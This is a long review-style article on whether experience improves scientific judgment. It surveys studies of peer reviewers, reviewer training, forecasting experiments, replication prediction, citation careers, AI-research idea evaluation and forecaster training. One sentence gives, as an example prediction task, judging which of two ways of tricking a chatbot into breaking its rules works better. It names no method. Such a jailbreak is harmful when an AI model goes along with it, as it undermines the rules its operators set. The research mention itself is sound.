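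They found only four earlier studies of the question, and senior reviewers did not do better in any of them. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, the highest-status reviewers had the lowest proportion of good reviews. At the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, younger reviewers and those with training in epidemiology or statistics did better, but age and training together explained only 2% of the variation in quality. In one study, a reviewer who was under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor and didn't know who the authors were had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics. However, only 4% of the reviewers had all four characteristics, and only three editors rated the reviews.

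### Fourteen years of scores

Those studies compared different people, so they can't show how one person changes. Callaham and a biostatistician, Charles McCulloch, later followed the same journal's reviewers over 14 years, in a study published in print in 2011. A news digest, *The Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers* (2010), reports that 84 editors scored 14,808 reviews by 1,499 reviewers. About 92% of the reviewers got worse over time, though very slowly. The Scholarly Kitchen's *That Certain Age* (2011) describes the decline as small but statistically significant.

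Callaham and McCulloch suggested that ageing might be partly responsible, according to Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010). *Peer Review*, a guide for reviewers, lists two more of their suggestions, that reviewers become busier and that editors come to expect more. If editors' expectations rose, the reviewers themselves may not have changed at all. Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review* reports that the analysis allowed for some editors marking more harshly than others. That adjustment wouldn't necessarily help if every editor became a little stricter each year.

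In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a reply to a reader's letter, Callaham (2007) wrote that good reviewers generally stay good for many years, although a modest proportion deteriorate. This is compatible with a very slow average decline. The scores show no sign of a learning curve like the radiologists'.

### Can a journal train its reviewers?

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the largest trial of reviewer training, run by the *BMJ*. The researchers randomly assigned 609 of the journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them three papers containing deliberate errors, several months apart. The trial's analysis included 418 of the 609 reviewers, according to a later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016).

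After training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. The self-taught group's reviews also scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group's on a five-point quality scale, a difference Schroter and colleagues thought too small to matter to an editor. Neither gain was apparent six months later.

Training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84% in the trained groups, 76% in the untrained group). Rejection is sensible for a paper with nine major errors, but the trial included no sound paper for comparison, so it is unclear whether training improved reviewers' judgment or only made them harsher.

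In 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined ten randomised trials of training for reviewers, two of them with people who review grant applications. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers* gives these results:

| What reviewers got | What the trials measured | Size | Average difference | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails reminding them to use reporting checklists | Share of checklist items that the paper reported properly | 2 trials, 421 papers | +2 percentage points | Moderate |
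| Training | Errors found, out of nine | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | +0.55 | Low |
| Training | Ratings of review quality | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | +0.13 standard deviations | Low |
| Training | Change in ratings of review quality | 5 trials, 258 reviewers | −0.15 standard deviations | Low |
| A video course | Agreement between grant reviewers | 1 trial, 75 reviewers | +0.14 points | Very low |
| Individual feedback on their scoring | Change in agreement between grant reviewers | 1 trial, 41 reviewers | +0.18 points | Low |

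Only the difference in errors found is clearly above zero. It seems to come from the *BMJ* trial, because the number of reviewers is the same. Cochrane's averages are 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. These differ from the averages in the published abstract, perhaps because they come from a different one of the three papers. By either set of figures, trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

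Journals may get more from recruiting someone with the right skill. Bruce and colleagues pooled two trials in which editors added a statistician to the usual reviewers, and the final papers were 0.58 standard deviations better.

### Fifty-two novices

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) receives about 5,000 papers a year and doesn't have enough experienced reviewers. For the 2020 conference, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues tried choosing reviewers by testing them instead of looking at their records (*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, 2020).

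The organisers advertised to master's students and junior doctoral students at five leading American universities, and 200 people signed up. Colleagues supplied 19 papers that had no public reviews. The 187 candidates who said which papers they would like to review each received one to review as if it were a real conference submission, and 134 sent in a review. The papers' own authors rated the reviews of 14 of the papers, and the organisers and an outside expert also read the reviews. The organisers invited the 52 candidates whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them, and all accepted.

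Few of these people could have become reviewers in the usual way. ICML let researchers nominate themselves if they had published at least two papers at top conferences and had reviewed for one. Only 12% of the 52 met both conditions, although 77% had published something.

The novices then reviewed real submissions, with some help. They could put questions to a senior researcher, and they saw examples of tasks such as leading a discussion among reviewers. When the organisers noticed that many first drafts criticised the authors rather than the paper, they asked for changes. Mentoring all 52 took about half as much work as one meta-reviewer's job. (A meta-reviewer is a senior researcher who oversees the reviewing of about 20 papers.)

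Meta-reviewers rated each review as below expectations (1), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3), without knowing which reviewers were novices.

| | Novices | Main pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by meta-reviewers | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Average length, in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Joined the discussion of a paper | 68% | 58% |
| Updated the review after the authors replied | 61% | 43% |
| Own rating of their expertise, out of 4 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
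| Own rating of their confidence, out of 4 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Papers to review | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The novices also beat the reviewers whom the conference had picked for their experience, their past performance or a meta-reviewer's recommendation. Those reviewers averaged 2.11. Judging from the confidence intervals, the novices led the main pool by about a third of a standard deviation, well above the 0.13 for training in the Cochrane review.

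The comparison favoured the novices in several ways. They had fewer papers to review, and the papers suited their interests better because the organisers matched them by hand. Meta-reviewers had no definition of quality and may have given credit for length. First-time reviewers may also try harder. At NeurIPS 2020, another large machine learning conference, people who had never reviewed for a major conference wrote slightly better reviews than those who had. ICML's novices had a larger lead, which suggests that selection or mentoring also helped. But the experiment had no group that passed the test and then got no mentor, so it can't separate the two effects.

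The experiment by Stelmakh and colleagues doesn't show that an average student reviews as well as an average professor, either, because the organisers picked the best 39% of those who sent in a review. It does show that organisers can use a single trial review to identify students who review well by the conference's own standard, whereas the records that Callaham and Tercier studied gave editors almost no help in finding good reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues would keep experienced reviewers. They suggest that juniors could check technical details such as proofs while seniors judge a paper's likely impact, which the ratings didn't measure separately.

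### A checklist for beginners

Medical researchers have tried splitting up the work in a similar way. Readers of a paper on a randomised trial need to know, for example, how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients dropped out and what harm the treatment did. They also need to know whether the researchers changed the main outcome after registering the trial, since this lets them pick whichever result looks best, but reviewers often don't check for it.

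Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 students and junior clinicians who had never reviewed a trial. Each took an online course in which they assessed extracts from published trials and got a detailed explanation after each one. They then checked one paper using COBPeer, an online tool with eight points on what the paper reports, broken down into specific yes-or-no questions, and a ninth on whether the main outcome changed. The researchers compared the beginners' answers with all the first-round comments by each paper's actual reviewers. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews decided the right answers.

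The beginners judged an average of 6.39 of the nine points correctly, and the journals' reviewers judged 5.03. The gap was much wider for problems that were really there:

| | Beginners with COBPeer | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting that they caught | 86% | 20% |
| Complete reporting that they wrongly faulted | 39% | 23% |
| Changed outcomes that they caught | 61% | 11% |
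| Unchanged outcomes that they wrongly faulted | 23% | 2% |

This comparison is not a fair test of ability, because nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to go through the nine points. They may have seen some gaps and not thought them worth mentioning. The beginners also raised more false alarms, which somebody would have to sort out. But for work that experts can break down into specific questions, years of experience seem to matter less than having a list of those questions. Judging by the reminders in the Cochrane review, an email may not be enough to make people go through them.

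### Forecasting an experiment

A forecast avoids the problem of rating a review, because it can be checked against the experiment's result. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran an experiment in which almost 10,000 online workers had ten minutes to alternate between pressing the "a" and "b" keys as many times as they could. The workers were split into 18 groups, whose instructions differed by about one paragraph. Some groups earned money for every 100 points, some earned it for charity, and others got only encouragement, such as a comparison with other people's scores.

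The economists, DellaVigna and Pope, then showed the results for three groups to 208 academics, mostly behavioural economists and psychologists, and asked them to forecast the average score in each of the other 15. Their 2016 working paper, *Predicting Experimental Results*, which became a journal article in 2018, reports how accurate the forecasts were.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and highly cited researchers less accurate than others. Economics doctoral students did at least as well as the academics, and behavioural economists had no clear advantage over other economists. Having written a paper on the idea behind a treatment didn't help either. The data rule out a benefit of more than about 8 points, compared with the typical academic's error of 169. Senior academics didn't seem to be rushing, since they spent about as long on the survey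 as their juniors.

Academics predicted the size of the scores more accurately than people with no research training. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the academics, business students were clearly less accurate, and online workers were much worse. But all three groups ranked the 15 treatments by effectiveness about as well as the academics did.

The two results are compatible because a forecaster can rank treatments correctly even if her estimates of their scores are wrong. Suppose three treatments produce average scores of 1,800, 1,950 and 2,100. A forecaster who predicts 1,500, 1,650 and 1,800 is 300 points too low on each but ranks them perfectly. Many online workers made this kind of mistake, and a quarter of them guessed at least 200 points too low on average. Which measure matters depends on the decision. A researcher choosing the most promising of several treatments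 needs the ranking, while one deciding how many participants to recruit also needs to know roughly how large the effect will be.

Averaging five academics' forecasts cut the error to 114 points, about a third less than a typical academic's. Accuracy on one treatment also predicted accuracy on the others. DellaVigna and Pope used early accuracy, along with signs of effort and confidence, to pick out the best fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, and this group beat the academics by 15% on forecasts not used to select them. The academics had expected the most cited among them to forecast best.

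An experiment in which people press two keys for money is very different from most research. A professor may know a great deal that would help predict the result of a difficult experiment but is no use in predicting this one.

### Will the result hold up?

Predicting whether a finding will replicate is closer to what scientists do when they decide which papers to believe. In four projects covering 103 published findings in the social sciences, groups of researchers, many of them graduate students, bet on which findings would replicate. The market prices correctly predicted the outcome 73% of the time.

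People without any training also do better than chance at predicting whether a study will replicate. Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020) interviewed Suzanne Hoogeveen and Alexandra Sarafoglou, who tested this with Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. Their 233 volunteers were right about 59% of the time after reading a short description of each study, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Someone who understood the papers had written the descriptions, which helped the volunteers.

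The most direct comparison of experienced and inexperienced forecasters comes from Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. The 88 beginners were undergraduates. The 98 experienced participants had published eight papers on average and scored far higher on a quiz about statistics and research methods, but more than half were still graduate students. Everyone privately estimated how likely a claim was to replicate, discussed it in a small group and then estimated again. Other researchers repeated 29 of the studies with enough participants to give a clear answer.

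After discussion, the beginners judged 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced participants 61%. On a measure that gives more credit for confident correct answers, the two groups were almost equal. Neither group did much better than someone predicting that every claim would replicate, who would have been right 66% of the time (19 of 29 claims).

The newest large study, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability*, collected forecasts for 3,000 social science papers and checked them against 37 replications. Prediction markets were right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%. With either method, a finding that replicated had about a 76% chance of getting a higher forecast than one that did not. These figures don't separate experienced forecasters from beginners. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys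 to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found weaker results for classic psychology findings. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes. The correlation for average survey answers was 0.26, which could easily be chance.

Researchers do worse when a question goes beyond repeating an old study. Marcoci and colleagues describe a project in which researchers had to predict whether established theories would hold in a new setting, and both surveys and markets were right only half the time. In another project, cancer researchers who had published an average of about 90 papers predicted whether five mouse studies would replicate. All five replications failed, but only 30% of the forecasts predicted this. Researchers with more widely cited work were more accurate, while specialists in the topic were less accurate. The citation result is some evidence that seniority helps, but five studies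 with the same outcome are a poor test of judgment.

### Reviewers who know the topic

When the material is hard to understand, knowing the subject well may matter more than having a long career. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health. She found that reviewers were better informed about applications close to their own work, but also more biased in favour of those applications.

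Bias and expertise would affect a reviewer's scores differently. Suppose a panel receives one strong and one weak application on a reviewer's own topic. If she is biased, she will mark both up. If she is well informed, she will tell them apart better than her colleagues do, so the gap between her two scores will be wider than theirs. Li concluded that, on balance, the reviewers' information improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. A panel that excluded everyone with an interest in the topic could therefore fund worse research.

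Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, also found that how well reviewers predicted a project's success depended on their knowledge of its subject. The study measured success by later publications, citations and similar indicators, so reviewers who know a topic may partly be predicting its popularity.

Agencies don't usually assign reviewers at random, so other differences between specialists and generalists could affect these results. In *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) describe a randomised trial designed to address this problem, due to run until mid-March 2026. They note that forecasting research in general finds little or no advantage from knowing the topic.

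Specialists sometimes predict results badly. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* cites earlier research that suggests cancer experts can't predict which new treatments will live up to their promise. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. The median virologist expected results of 30% for people with only the internet and 40% for people who also had a language model. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected 8% and 16% and came much closer to the actual results, though the groups were small. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

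### Why does experience help so little?

Perhaps nearly everyone in these studies already had most of the training that matters. The journal in Callaham and Tercier's study drops people who regularly write poor reviews, and only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory. Experience will look unimportant in a group like that even if it matters a lot in general. Suppose that, from first-year students to professors, experience has a correlation of *r* = 0.5 with the quality of reviews, so that it accounts for a quarter of the variation (*r*² = 0.25). If the spread of experience among a journal's reviewers is only *u* = 0.3 times as wide, and the relationship is a straight line, the correlation among them will be

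*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = 0.15 / √0.7725 ≈ 0.17,

and experience will account for only about 3% of the variation. That is close to what the *BMJ* found for its best predictors.

If a few years of training are enough to make people good at judging research, that could explain much of the evidence on reviewing, where even the novice reviewers at ICML were students at top universities, most of whom had published. It explains the evidence on forecasting less well, because people without that training should have done clearly worse. Undergraduates predicted replications as well as graduate students did, and online workers ranked DellaVigna and Pope's treatments as well as professors did.

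Poor measurement could also hide a real advantage. *The present and future of peer review* points out that people don't agree on what peer review is for, which makes it hard to say whether it has succeeded. If a senior reviewer says in two sentences that a study's question is pointless, an editor could easily give her a lower score than a student who lists twenty small faults. Even the answer a forecaster has to predict can be uncertain. The New York Times reported in 2026 that when at least five teams reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, all the teams got roughly the original result in only about 57% of cases.

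But bad measures can't be the whole explanation. DellaVigna and Pope's measure picked out the best forecasters, who kept their lead on new questions, yet senior forecasters did no better on it than junior ones. Bad measures also can't explain why experienced reviewers missed most of the planted errors. The explanation is more convincing for judgments of importance, which hardly any of these studies tested. Senior scientists may well be better at those.

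Reviewers seldom get feedback on whether they were right, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions we shouldn't expect them to improve much. A few trials have given them more feedback. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality* reports that the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent reviewers brief comments and the editor's score for their reviews, and that their later reviews got no better. Workshops were popular but didn't help either. The trials of written feedback were small, with 35, 95 and 22 reviewers in the final analyses.

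The feedback in those trials was also weak, since the editor may have missed the same errors as the reviewer. A surgeon who got marks out of five from a colleague, but never heard how his patients were doing, would probably learn slowly too. The beginners who trained for COBPeer were given the right answer and an explanation after every extract. They then caught most of the incomplete reporting, but they also had the checklist in front of them, so the study can't show how much the feedback helped.

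## Do scientists get better at choosing problems?

Senior scientists may still be better than their juniors at choosing problems, supposedly the slowest part of research judgment to learn. If scientists keep getting better at choosing problems throughout their careers, their later papers should on average be more important than their earlier ones.

### Luck multiplied by Q

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper had received ten years after publication and found where each physicist's most cited paper came in the sequence of their work. It was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late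 in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Most physicists published their most cited paper early or in mid-career. But when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers, the timing of the top paper looked the same. The timing depended only on how many papers physicists wrote each year.

Luck can't be the whole explanation, because physicists with one very highly cited paper also tended to get more citations for their other papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore described the citations *c* of a paper as

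*c* = *Q* × *p*.

Here *p* is the luck of the project, which varies from paper to paper in the same way for everyone, and *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist. In their data a typical *p* is about 2.5. Two scientists with a *Q* of 2 and a *Q* of 6 would do as follows:

| Luck of the project (*p*) | Citations if *Q* = 2 | Citations if *Q* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (1) | 2 | 6 |
| Typical (2.5) | 5 | 15 |
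| Very good, about one project in 60 (20) | 40 | 120 |

The weaker scientist's lucky project gets more citations than the stronger one's typical project. If luck varied as much as it did in the data, a random paper by the weaker scientist would get more citations than a random paper by the stronger one about 21% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, *Q* accounts for only about 18% of the variation in citations between papers, and luck accounts for the rest.

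Sinatra and colleagues tested whether *Q* changes by calculating it separately for the first and second halves of the work of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1% of them, the difference was no bigger than luck would produce. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that people in other creative careers can also produce their best work at any point.

This is a weak test for any one person. For a physicist with 50 papers, luck alone could easily make the second *Q* anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7 times the first, so the test could miss a 50% improvement. But if most physicists had improved that much, *Q* would have tended to rise over their careers, and Sinatra and colleagues saw no such trend.

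### What a constant Q leaves open

A constant *Q* is evidence against the idea that established scientists keep getting better at choosing problems for decades. It is much weaker evidence about how they first became good at it.

*Q* covers more than the choice of problem. The formula gives everyone's projects the same spread of *p*, so a physicist who always picked problems that were twice as promising would have twice the *Q*, as would one who picked ordinary problems and solved them twice as well. Good students, money and a famous employer could also raise *Q*, and Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where it comes from. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't require talent, in which scientists cite papers at random and copy some of the references they find there.

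Judgment could therefore improve while something else declines, such as the time a professor has for her own research. Scientists also tend to become better known, which should bring them more citations for the same work. If so, a constant *Q* might mean that their papers get slightly worse.

Scientists may also do most of their learning before or soon after their first paper. The first half of a 50-paper career can last ten years, and a big improvement between the first paper and the fifth would hardly change the average for those 25 papers. Supervisors usually choose a student's first problems, so the earliest papers partly reflect the supervisor's judgment. But the top paper's position was still random when Sinatra and colleagues left out papers with more than one author.

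The data also include only people who stayed in physics for at least 20 years, so someone who chose problems badly, failed to improve and left after three papers would be missing.

### Hot streaks

A scientist's top paper falls at a random point in their career, but their best papers tend to come close together. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that the two most cited papers of a career were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as expected by chance. Their data covered 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors.

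A model can reproduce this pattern by assuming that a scientist has a usual level of impact, rises to a higher level for a while (a "hot streak") and then falls back. By this measure, 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. Streaks most often lasted about 3.7 years. They could begin at any point in a career, which is why the timing of a scientist's top paper looks random. Scientists didn't publish more papers than usual during a streak, but the papers got more citations.

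So a scientist's level isn't really constant, as a single *Q* implies. But a hot streak doesn't look much like learning either. Someone who has learned to choose better problems should go on choosing them, whereas these scientists seem to have found one good problem and eventually used it up. (The model does assume the same usual level before and after a streak, so it could miss a slow improvement.)

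What do scientists do just before a streak? Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, grouped each scientist's papers into topics and measured how widely they were spread. If a scientist writes *n* papers and a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of them is on topic *i*, the spread is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub> / log *n*.

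Ten papers give an *H* of 0 if they are all on one topic, 0.70 if they are split evenly among five topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic.

Scientists worked on an unusually wide range of topics before a hot streak, a run of unusually high-impact work, and on an unusually narrow range during it. Those who explored several topics and then concentrated on one were 19.2% more likely to start a streak than the baseline. Those who explored without then concentrating, or concentrated without exploring first, were less likely to start one than chance would predict. The topic they settled on tended not to be the newest, most popular or most highly cited of those they had tried.

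A scientist may not need to know in advance which problem is best if she can try several, see how each goes and then commit to one. But the study can't show that exploring causes success. A scientist who happens to make a discovery will naturally drop her other topics to work on it, and her record will show the same shift from several topics to one.

### Which of two ideas will work?

Citations are a slow and indirect way to test strategic judgment. In AI research, a tester can ask people directly which ideas will work, because the answers can often be checked within weeks.

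In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers descriptions of two competing ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. For example, researchers might predict which of two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules would succeed more often. The correct answers came from published papers, but the descriptions left out the results.

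In one study, 25 researchers in language processing made predictions about pairs of ideas, with five researchers assigned to each of five topics. The researchers had written 18.6 papers on average, and about two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

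The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by guessing. An individual's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time. When Wen and colleagues picked out the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers, these experts were right 60% of the time. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-tossers would average about 69%, so this result isn't good evidence that some experts had better taste.

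Wen and colleagues used only 45 pairs, which they chose because they considered them challenging. With so small a sample, the true accuracy of the experts' majority vote on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The study also doesn't compare experienced researchers with beginners, although one participant had written only two papers and another had written 90. Even if half the 222 usable predictions had come from each group, the study could have reliably detected only a gap of about 19 percentage points or more. It therefore gives no sign that experience helps, but it is a weak test. DellaVigna and Pope ran a larger test with behavioural experiments, and senior academics did no better in that one either.

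OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 improved from 51.9% to 77% correct on a larger set of 1,585 pairs after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with the correct answers and let it search older papers. On the experts' 45 pairs, it got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22, a gap that chance could explain. It also got 21 out of 33 right on unpublished ideas, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the result on the larger set, though Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the model relies on irrelevant clues in the descriptions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to much smaller models.

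The trained model's success suggests that it is possible to learn which ideas work, at least for ideas that benchmarks can compare. The experts may not have learned this because they saw too few outcomes. A researcher who finishes three projects a year would need 2,000 years to produce 6,000 results. She can also learn from other people's papers, but she may read them for their methods without trying to predict the results.

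### Ratings before and after the experiment

Choosing between two finished descriptions is easier than deciding whether a rough idea deserves months of work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) studied something closer to that decision. It started with 43 ideas for language-processing research, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already rated the ideas. Si and colleagues randomly assigned them to 43 researchers, within topics those researchers preferred. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

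| Average rating, out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers clearly preferred the AI's ideas. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, though with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' ratings fell more than the human ideas' ratings did, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

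The human ideas' average ratings hardly changed, apart from the overall score, but averages can stay the same even when reviewers can't tell good ideas from bad, as long as the ideas that do better than expected offset those that do worse. Si and colleagues found that an idea's first rating was mostly only weakly related to its later one. Among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting at first even tended to be rated less exciting later.

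The later ratings are still opinions, though better-informed ones. A good idea could also have failed because the person carrying it out made a mistake or needed more than 100 hours. But a research group faces the same problem when it picks projects, and in this study reviewers' enthusiasm for an idea poorly predicted how the finished work turned out.

### Do AI safety researchers agree on good ideas?

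In AI safety, it can be hard to say what would count as an idea working, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether researchers agreed with each other about research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by a language model. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

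Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, the two researchers in the other pair agreed only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the first researcher felt strongly confident. Agreement reached 83% when a confident researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five, though this is based on only about 18 comparisons.

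Recordings of the discussions help explain why people disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work. More experience might well fix the gaps in knowledge. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Years of research will settle these disagreements only if researchers eventually find out who was right.

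Baig and colleagues turned 92 of the clearest comparisons into a test for language models. They estimate that human researchers would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Anthropic, the AI company where two of the three researchers work, reports 83% agreement on a stricter measure that covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and most of the others did no better than chance.

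These scores measure whether someone shares other researchers' preferences, and researchers can agree on a bad idea. A model that scored 100% would be good at predicting what this group likes, but its choices might not produce better research.

### How much better are the best researchers?

If these tests are right, researchers may differ little in judgment, though many people in AI think they differ a lot. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes an estimate of the difference in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) because better judgment lets a company make more progress with the same experiments. The model sets the judgment of top researchers, about three standard deviations above the median, at 3.7 times that of the median researcher. An earlier scenario by the group put the gap within one company at about three times.

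The group assumes that taste improves by roughly the same factor with each standard deviation, 3.7<sup>1/3</sup> or about 1.55. Taste nine standard deviations above the median would then be about 50 times as good. Nobody can check this, because no human has ever been that far above the median. The model includes an upper limit on taste, which slows this growth. Within the human range, the group checked the assumption against a survey of 12 people. The answers fitted it fairly well, but the group warned against relying on them.

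Citations offer a rough comparison. In Sinatra and colleagues' data, a physicist three standard deviations above the median would have about four times the median *Q*. That is close to 3.7, but *Q* also includes skill at carrying out projects, reputation and everything else that brings citations. Citations to physics papers may also have little to do with progress per experiment in AI.

Pay differs far more. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that the highest-paid AI researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc, but calls vastly superior ability the "naive explanation" for the gap. Slightly better judgment can be worth a lot to a company that spends heavily on computing. If a researcher's choices make a $1 billion annual computing budget 3% more productive, they are worth $30 million a year.

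The 3.7 estimate therefore rests largely on opinion, and the people who gave those opinions probably judged top researchers partly by their successes, which also depend on luck. A better estimate would come from asking top and median researchers to choose among the same untested ideas, then testing every idea, including those nobody picked.

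## How much can an hour of training improve forecasts?

A researcher who picks the more promising of two ideas is making a forecast, and forecasting is one of the few parts of research judgment that anyone has tried to teach in a large randomised experiment. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers to predict world events between 2011 and 2015. It won tournaments run by IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services, and tested whether less than an hour of training would make its volunteers more accurate.

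### The volunteers and the training

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results from all four tournaments, each of which lasted about nine months. The volunteers came from professional societies, research centres, alumni groups and blogs. In the last two years, 83% were men, their average age was 41, and two-thirds had some graduate education. They could earn up to $250 in gift certificates for answering enough questions, regardless of how good their answers were.

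The researchers randomly assigned people to training or no training, and those who came back the next year stayed in the same group. Each year, forecasters chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They gave a probability for each one they chose and could change it until the question closed. They could also see their own scores and ranks.

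The training had two versions in the first year. One taught probability, including how to average several estimates, when to use a statistical model and which biases to look out for. It also taught people to start from a comparison class, a set of similar cases in which they could count how often the event had happened. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2003. By their count, 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East, or about 17%, had weapons of mass destruction. An analyst would need strong evidence about Iraq itself to justify a much higher estimate.

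The other version taught people to imagine best and worst cases and to question their assumptions, much as intelligence analysts already did. The project merged the two in the second year and later added quizzes and advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

### Four years of scores

The project used the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". For a yes-or-no question this is

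2(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is again the forecast and *o* the outcome. Scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version described earlier, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5.

The project averaged each forecaster's daily scores from their first forecast until the question closed. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance for 60 days and then 10% for the last 40, and it doesn't happen. She scores 0.18 a day for the first 60 days and 0.02 a day for the rest, for an average of about 0.12.

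| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 (152 people) | 0.38 for probability (119), 0.38 for scenarios (113) | 10% and 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports gains of 6% to 11%, but its table gives 12% for the second year.

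A 10% gain can reflect a small change in probabilities. Someone who always gives the actual outcome the same probability *q* scores 2(1 − *q*)², so improving from 0.42 to 0.38 means raising *q* from about 54% to about 56%. Real forecasts vary, so the same gain could also come from correcting a few big mistakes. If five of a forecaster's every 100 forecasts give a 95% chance to events that don't happen, lowering those five to 70% would improve her average score by about 0.04.

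The gain looks larger when compared with how much forecasters differ from one another. After adjustment for question difficulty, the average trained forecaster did better than about 73% of untrained forecasters in the second year and about 61% in the fourth.

### Practice, effort and talent

A previous year in the tournament did not significantly improve forecasts by itself. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both averaged 0.39. In the third, untrained veterans averaged 0.36 and untrained newcomers 0.33.

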